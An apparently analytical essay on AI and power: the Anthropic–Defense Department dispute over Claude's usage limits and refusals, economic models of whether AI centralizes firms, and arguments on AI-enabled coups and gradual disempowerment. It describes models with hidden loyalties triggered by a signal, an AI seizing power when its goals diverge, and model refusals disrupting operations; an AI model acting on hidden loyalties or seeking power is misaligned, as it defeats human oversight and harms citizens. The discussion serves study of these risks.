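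American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two.

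Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, objected to terms that restricted it more than the law does. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

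On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that can exclude a company from defense contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

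Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Defense Department found it much harder to stop. It was still moving classified work to other models in September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

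Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. Lin ruled on the first challenge on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because the company cannot access or alter a model once the department has it. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. The law covered sabotage by an "adversary", and she also saw no evidence of one. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

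On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law behind that designation covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The majority ruled that the potential for Claude's training to constrain operations was enough. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusals at an agency and accepted the department's fear that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

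Different wording explains much of the disagreement between the courts, but they also disagreed about motive. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin attributed it to the company's public criticism. The deadline was certainly about the contract term. But a ban on all business with military contractors goes far beyond avoiding a model that might refuse an order, so Lin's explanation fits the ban better.

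Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

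Until then, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, but the department can still order contractors in writing to remove Claude from its projects. Other parts of the government have kept buying from Anthropic. On 1 December, the company began offering its newest security model to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud.

### Who should set the terms?

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Elected governments have a good claim to decide how they use these models, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Amodei. Officials also know things about an operation that a supplier does not. And if five suppliers each forbid different uses, a commander has to remember which model may do what. A law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier's model and to any model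 the government trained itself.

But "all lawful uses" leaves the executive branch's own lawyers to judge first what is lawful, and the law may not yet account for what machine agents can do. An agency that lawfully bought location data on a million phones used to lack the staff to study more than a few of the owners. Machine agents could study all of them without any change in the law.

A supplier can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks is unsuitable, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum load. That argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which rests largely on a view about what the law ought to allow. Even in the case of surveillance, a refusal only sends the government to another seller, as long as one offers different terms. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance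 and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, the companies would in effect be making policy.

Punishing a refusal can also do harm, because suppliers might drop limits that their other customers want. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked led to a designation.

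The two sides might find it easier to agree on the danger that worried the appeals court, a model that refuses during an operation. Unlike a contract term, which both sides can read before signing, a refusal that comes from training may appear only in use. The department already tests each new Claude model before approving it. It could add scenarios like Park's, drawn from its own operations, and reject any model that refuses an order the department needs it to follow.

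## Economic arguments on whether control centralizes

The Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who sets the terms for one company's model. Economists have asked more broadly whether decisions will move toward the top of organizations or away from it as machine agents improve. Most of them start from a 1945 article by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek.

### Knowledge of time and place

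In the 1930s and early 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", of which each person has only a little. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

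Much of this knowledge disappears when someone turns it into statistics. A report that a port has 500 tons of spare cargo space lumps together a ship that leaves tonight and one that needs repairs. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot". He also thought economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a board could draw up one plan and keep to it.

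The man on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and he learns it from prices. When a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know why.

Hayek's case against central planning was about whole economies, but a company has a similar problem when its head office plans for its branches. He argued that local knowledge is hard to pass on and that no single mind could process all of it, and AI may weaken both claims.

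### When headquarters should own everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of how AI could centralize control builds on an economic theory of ownership. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, and the owner of an asset decides anything about its use that the contract leaves open. Suppose a manager at a café chain works to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat, an effort no contract could specify. If she owns the ovens, she could leave the chain and still profit from what she learned, so she can demand a good share of the revenue. If the chain owns them, she has less bargaining power, so she makes less effort.

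As long as a café manager's knowledge of what to bake stays in her head, the chain gains nothing by owning the ovens, because they are worth little without her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that managers should then own the ovens, which is a version of Hayek's conclusion. The result can change if AI captures what the manager knows, for example by learning from sales data or from recordings of skilled staff doing work they couldn't explain. The chain can then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and run the cafés centrally.

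It can only coordinate as many cafés as it can keep track of. Let *N* be the number of cafés and *K* the number headquarters can handle. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let *α* be the fraction of that value, before any gain from coordination, that she could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

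With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to exceed about 6.0 if headquarters can handle only 20 of them. Coordination would then have to make a manager's extra hour of work six times as valuable, which few businesses could hope for. If headquarters can handle 50, the required *λ* falls to 2.4. If it can handle all 100, the required *λ* is 1.2, so a gain of just over 20 percent is enough.

When managers own the cafés, all 100 count, each at 1 plus about 0.2 for what the manager could do alone, for a total of 120. When headquarters owns them, only the *K* cafés it can handle count, each at *λ*. If it can handle 20, *λ* must be 6 to reach 120. This comparison understates the value of headquarters ownership because it counts the other 80 cafés as worth nothing, when a real chain would presumably let their managers carry on as before.

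The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may still be better where the condition fails, for instance because headquarters' own work is especially valuable and headquarters works harder when it owns the assets.

The formula also compares who owns a business, not who makes its everyday decisions. A chain can own every café and let the managers choose the menu, and a franchisee can own her shop but bake whatever the head office's screen suggests. Walmart already owned its stores when it centralized ordering, so the formula does little to predict how AI will affect a store manager's authority.

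### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In a franchise, headquarters has much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as its understanding of marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. With good enough AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyze her customers as well as a large company does, and might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task.

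He also expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI.

In the formula, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher *α*. If she could realize 70 percent of the value of her effort on her own, instead of 20 percent, the required *λ* with *K* at 100 would rise from 1.2 to 1.7. Her *α* matters more as AI improves, because *K* can't exceed the number of cafés. Once headquarters can keep track of every café, more processing power no longer lowers the required *λ*, but better AI for the owner can still raise it.

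Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may become transferable too, and that local ownership could then work where it previously didn't. But they argue that central ownership will still be more attractive where the units depend heavily on one another.

That seems right for an airline. A plane that leaves Chicago late delays passengers in Denver, and the manager at either airport can do little alone, so *λ* is high and *α* is low. Hair salons are different because a busy day at one hardly affects the others. If *α* is 0.9, the condition requires a *λ* above 1.9 even when headquarters can process everything, and it is hard to imagine coordination nearly doubling the value of a hairdresser's effort. Both sides may therefore be right about different industries.

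Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list decisions that AI may leave to people on the spot. These include rare cases with little data, decisions that depend on reading someone's face, and decisions that people simply want a human to make, such as a judge's sentence. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving, though local decision-making may keep an advantage in times of turbulence or innovation. Hayek might have replied that most important decisions are made in such times.

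Goldfarb also suggests that coordination doesn't require a common owner. Shopify, which hosts online shops, provides small sellers with payment systems and analytics, and each seller still decides what to sell. But a café owner who leaves a franchise and then runs her shop on one company's AI still depends on a supplier that can raise its price or change the model, even though she now chooses the menu. Goldfarb recognizes that wide access depends on continued competition between models, and thinks regulation that permits open models would help.

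### Where new local knowledge comes from

The formula accounts for the café manager making less effort under central ownership, but it assumes that headquarters already has her knowledge. She may not want to share it, especially if she expects to lose her bargaining power, as the retailer did once the wholesaler knew everything he knew.

Local knowledge also goes out of date, as the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu pointed out in his 2023 Khaleej Times column *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* He reads Hayek's argument as mainly about adapting to change, and therefore about creating information as much as using it. A computer that could process all existing data would address only part of that argument. If a factory near the café moves to a night shift, somebody has to notice that people now want breakfast at 6 p.m.

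Acemoglu later worked with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on a model of how people create knowledge. According to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), people who study a particular problem usually also learn something general, which adds to what everyone knows. AI agents that supply the answer weaken the incentive to learn, so shared knowledge erodes and, in the worst case, gradually disappears. This result is theoretical, but a chain that copies its managers' knowledge into software and then gives them no reason to learn more could face a small version of the problem, with software that relies on two-year-old information about the neighborhood.

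A related difficulty is deciding what information to collect. Walker's *Context Engineering*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that AI can process anything and that this decision is the hard part. The plant manager whose machine runs badly in humid weather had this problem with headquarters. Language models make it less severe, since she can now mention the weather in an ordinary email, but she still has to think it worth mentioning.

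At least one AI company agrees with Hayek. In a statement that the Wall Street Journal reported and the blogger DBx (2026) quoted, Thinking Machines described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately by those who acquired it" and argued that a centralized intelligence would have as much trouble gathering it as a central planner would. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but more computing power doesn't give a centralized system access to knowledge that people hold privately.

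### AI that acts and AI that advises

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) shows that a great deal depends on whether AI works by itself or only gives advice, a distinction missing from the argument so far.

In a standard economic model, less knowledgeable people do routine jobs and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers", whose time is scarce. If workers can solve 80 percent of their problems, and each request for help takes a solver half as long as a job takes a worker, one solver can support ten workers. If workers can solve 90 percent, one solver can support 20.

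Ide and Talamàs then add AI, which can be *autonomous*, able to do jobs or help others with them, or *non-autonomous*, able only to help. The table applies their equations to an example in which people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them. Each request for help again takes half as long as a job, and the AI can solve 85 percent of problems. The figures are a person's pay for the time one job takes, with a successfully completed job worth 1.

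| Person | No AI | Autonomous AI | AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| As knowledgeable as the AI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

The most knowledgeable people do best with autonomous AI, because it gives them plenty of cheap routine work to supervise. They do worse with an AI that only advises, because it can't do that work and competes with them as an adviser. The least knowledgeable people benefit most from the AI that only advises, because it can't take their jobs. People who know about as much as the AI lose from both kinds of AI. If the autonomous AI were much weaker, the least knowledgeable would lose from it too, because the best experts would switch from helping human workers to helping machines, leaving those workers with less capable help.

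Total output is higher with autonomous AI. Part of it goes to the owners of the computers, who in this example collect 0.85 for each agent they rent out. They collect nothing when AI only advises, because some computing power is then left unused. The model assumes this surplus, but actual suppliers do charge for advice.

The model describes pay and who helps whom, so it doesn't directly show who has the right to decide. Still, an employee with a good AI adviser can finish a difficult case that she would otherwise have sent to her superiors, while an expert who supervises a hundred agents has taken over work that a hundred people used to do with some judgement of their own. AI that advises therefore seems more likely to keep decisions low in an organization, and AI that acts autonomously seems more likely to move them higher up. The model assumes that everyone can rent the same AI at the same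 price, which fits Goldfarb's view. If a few companies kept the best AI to themselves, their experts would gain an advantage that the table leaves out.

A little evidence supports the first effect. Buteau's *AI Delegation Is a Management Choice, Not a Capability Test* summarizes a study of company founders. Those who had formally built AI into their companies were more likely to report that employees escalated fewer problems because they could solve them with AI's help. These companies may have differed from the others in other ways, and founders may not know about problems that employees no longer mention.

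### What the evidence on firm size covers

The long-run figures favor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They report that the four largest American retailers made less than 15 percent of retail sales in the 1970s and make more than 40 percent today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest companies in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

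Most of this growth came before language models, and a good part of it before companies made much use of machine learning. It had other causes too, such as private-equity firms increasingly buying small businesses and merging them into chains. Market share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions within a company, because a company with a tenth of the market can still let its branch managers order their own stock.

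*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists American companies employed between 2010 and 2018. When a company's AI investment grew by one standard deviation more than others', its sales grew about 20 percent more and its employment 18 percent more. The link was much stronger for companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The results held after accounting for spending on other information technology. They also held when the analysis used only the differences in AI hiring that came from companies' older ties to universities strong in AI research, which makes it less likely that the link arose simply because growing companies hired more specialists.

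However, these companies grew by developing new products, and apparently not for the reason Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give. In their model, headquarters runs existing units better together, which should lower costs or raise sales per worker, but Babina and colleagues found neither effect. The companies also needed scarce specialists to use AI at all, whereas a small company can now rent a capable model by the month. Large companies may have lost some of that advantage since 2018, though they still have more data.

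The best evidence on managers' authority is still the Census study that linked predictive analytics to less delegation in factories, but its data end in 2015. Those tools were most common in stable industries, where Hayek's argument against central planning is weakest.

Most research on the language-model period doesn't measure whether control centralizes. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, examines which skills companies stopped emphasizing after generative AI appeared. That is relevant to whether expertise will survive, but not to who makes decisions. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, cites emerging evidence that companies flatten their hierarchies when they adopt AI, and models this as an increase in the number of people a manager can supervise. But a flatter company can be more or less centralized. A manager whose team grows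 from five people to ten may use software to control each of them more closely, or may let them decide more for themselves.

There is good evidence that concentration has risen, and moderate evidence, ending in 2018, that AI contributed to it. There is almost no evidence on whether language models move decisions up or down inside a company.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted one-employee companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign that AI may amplify concentration. Goldfarb thinks such a company could just as well represent "radical decentralization", with individuals competing against large corporations. Counting such companies won't settle the argument if they are consistent with both views.

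Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing whether companies centralize decisions after adopting AI. A good test would record who may change a price, an order or a work schedule without permission, and how often they do so, before and after adoption. It would also have to separate AI that headquarters installs from AI that branch staff obtain for themselves, because only the second kind can be used to test Goldfarb's claim that AI will give local people headquarters' abilities.

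Franchises would be a good place to test these arguments, because franchisees can leave. Suppose a café owner has sales of $1 million a year and pays the chain 6 percent, or $60,000. If $5,000 worth of AI could replace the chain's forecasts and marketing advice, the chain's brand and bulk discounts would have to be worth at least $55,000 to her for staying to make sense. If Goldfarb is right, more franchisees should leave when their contracts end, or stay only for a lower fee, and those who leave should stay in business. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, chains should be buying out their franchisees, especially where the outlets depend on one another.

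Former franchisees might also all run their cafés on the same AI model. Researchers would then have to find out how easily the owners could switch models before counting these cafés as evidence for decentralization.

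## Arguments about political power

Most people can't easily leave a government they dislike, the way a café owner can leave a franchise when her contract ends. One of their protections is that soldiers, police and officials sometimes fail to carry out the government's orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in despite the troops and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders.

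A ruler or the head of a large company would need fewer such people with capable machine agents. In 2025, one team of researchers described how a small group might then deliberately take power, and another described a loss of influence that might happen without anyone planning it.

### Taking power with fewer people

The first argument comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It runs roughly as follows:

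1. Anyone who seizes power, or stays in office unlawfully, needs many people to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse.
2. Machine agents will become able to do much of those people's work, including in armies and police forces.
3. A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could make such agents loyal to himself, openly or in secret.
4. Nobody else would be able to stop him in time.

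A small group could therefore seize power, or entrench itself, without wide support.

The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose an order needs 200 officers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 28,500. If agents that always obey replace 190 of the officers, that chance rises to about 60 percent. Real officers watch one another, so they are more likely to refuse together or not at all, and one refusal may not stop a coup. But a single officer can warn a court or a newspaper.

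Two hundred copies of one model would tend to respond alike, so they would not offer 200 separate chances of refusal. Whether they refused would depend largely on how the supplier trained the model and who can change its instructions.

People also refuse orders less reliably than the first premise suggests. Australian officials had clear legal advice against Robodebt's income averaging before it began, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. People may be more likely to refuse an order to drag lawmakers out of a parliament than an order to send unlawful letters.

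The argument depends most on the third premise, because agents that refused the same orders as people would be just as much of an obstacle. Researchers could test the premise by giving a model simulated orders to detain judges or cancel an election, with the permissions and instructions an agency would give it. They could then give serving officers the same orders in an exercise and compare the responses. This test might miss a secret loyalty, because a model could behave normally until it received a particular signal. To find such a loyalty, inspectors would probably have to examine the training data and check who had access to the model.

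### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to make the third premise false by design. They call agents that would break the law for their principals "AI henchmen", and propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal action even if the official in charge of it insisted.

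The usual alternative is to hold people liable for what their agents do. That works less well for governments, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Someone who takes over the government may not have to worry about courts at all.

Earlier legal scholars mostly doubted that software could follow the law, since programmers would have to translate vague statutes into exact code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Future agents could look up the current law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that a government should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any power. Instructions alone are not enough, as the break-ins by AI developers' own agents showed in 2026.

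The proposal would also give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation.

It is harder to decide whose reading of the law an agent should follow. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. The department withdrew its main memo on torture two years later. An agent that deferred to the government's lawyers would have gone along with the waterboarding, while one that waited for a court ruling might have waited for years. If the agent had relied on its own reading, the supplier that trained it would have gained a say over government policy. The Defense Department objected to a supplier having such a say in its dispute with Anthropic.

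A narrower rule might work better. An agent could refuse only plainly illegal orders, such as an order to ignore a final court ruling, and refer doubtful ones to a person outside the chain of command. This would cover the orders to Yoon's troops better than Robodebt, whose illegality depended on how officials read a benefits law. An agent that mistook one lawful order in 1,000 for a plainly illegal one would still wrongly refuse about 1,000 in every million.

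No version of the rule helps if a leader changes the law first. A parliament controlled by his party could grant him emergency powers, and a law-following agent would then enforce them.

The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025. The resulting report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), calls such agents "plausibly desirable" but does not claim that the participants agreed.

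Competition among suppliers is another protection, aimed at the fourth premise. If three companies each supply a third of an army's agents, the head of one company can't take over the whole army with a secretly loyal model. But competition does less to restrain a head of government, who can drop a supplier that refuses him, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic. The protection would also weaken if a few firms dominated the market.

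### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument in which nobody needs to want more power. They apply it to the economy, culture and the state:

1. These systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply.
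3. As the need for people falls, their deliberate control weakens too.
4. The systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because a company that gains wealth can use it to influence the state, and a state can use its power over the economy.

People would therefore lose influence over all three, perhaps for good.

The argument about the state is that it would depend less on workers for taxes, security and administration. Suppose workers supply 70 percent of a government's revenue through taxes on their wages and spending. If half of them strike, the government loses 35 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI companies' profits later supply most of the revenue and workers only 15 percent, the government loses 7.5 percent in the same strike. It would also need fewer police officers, so it would have less reason to worry about whether they sympathized with the strikers.

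Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Such governments have less need to listen to their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could shift the problem instead of solving it. People who once supported the government through their taxes would come to depend on it, which would give the government leverage over them.

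Retirees are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. This suggests that deliberate control can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire, and people still count the votes and enforce the results.

These arguments depend most on how much institutions serve people because they need them, which can be tested by looking at oil-rich countries. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no such general tendency. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it remained one. Oil is a limited test, since even an oil-rich country needs people to staff its army and offices.

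Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. These figures would measure how far AI has replaced people, but not whether institutions had become less responsive as a result. To test that, researchers could compare agencies that automate at different times and check whether complaints, elections and court rulings still change what each agency does.

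### Who would end up in control

In the coup argument, a few people end up in charge. They have real authority over the agents, and perhaps formal authority too once they have rewritten the constitution. The argument depends on the agents doing what those few people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the people at the top may lose control. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI would advise them on which to pass, draft them and carry them out. The politicians would keep formal authority over decisions they had no time to understand. Even if every agent followed its instructions, the system as a whole could drift away from what people want.

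One contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a leader who used AI to seize power would make it easier for the AI to take power itself, if its goals differed from his. He would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. Gradual cuts to the number of officials and soldiers would also make a later coup easier, even if nobody intended that.

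### Facial recognition after unrest in China

Some of the best evidence on AI and political control concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security bodies and facial-recognition companies.

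Local governments bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 events in a prefecture (the level below a province), was associated with an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, thunder or rain in a particular place can affect whether people protest there too, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. When the economists used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

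They also tested whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they have had trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. The economists instead measured how much weather favorable to unrest raised the number of incidents in each. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, for example from eight additional incidents to six. Where police had accumulated both the software and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that public hospitals, schools and banks had bought, which makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local governments.

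Although the weather was close to random, the purchases were not, so other differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. The reduction of a quarter was also only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The study supports the idea that rulers can come to need fewer people. A year after a police department bought facial recognition technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The study offers no evidence on whether agents would obey orders that officers would reject, because facial recognition is a form of decision support. It can identify a face in a crowd, but an officer still has to make the arrest and can refuse.

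Another result fits Kulveit and colleagues' point that states and companies may strengthen each other. Within two years of winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, or 49 percent more, including some for commercial customers.

### How fast people could become dispensable

Both arguments assume that organizations will put capable agents to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which draws on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products. In his example, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and people adapt only later to what it makes possible. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that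 tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

On this view, a model that can pass a tax inspector's exam is still far from replacing tax inspectors. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had no machine agents in November 2026. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact but accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, because organizations and institutions take time to change.

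Slow adoption is a better but incomplete answer to the coup argument. An army that takes 20 years to automate has that long to notice that its agents obey one man. But a coup could happen before the state is fully automated, because it only requires agents in enough of the posts where a refusal would matter. Leaders who fear for their position also have a reason to automate quickly. Chinese police bought facial recognition within months of unrest, though buying software is quicker than reorganizing a police force around it.

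Kulveit and colleagues already allow for slow change in their argument, so delay alone doesn't refute it. Delay matters only if people use the time while they still have leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques their scenario and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's similar one, points out that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power.

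That assumption could fail if AI put millions of office staff out of work before it could replace soldiers and police. The displaced staff could still vote and protest, and a government that depended on them might restrict automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this resistance, because a country that restricted automation would fall behind others that did not. Governments' first responses were mixed. In 2026 California restricted automated firing, while the European Union postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.
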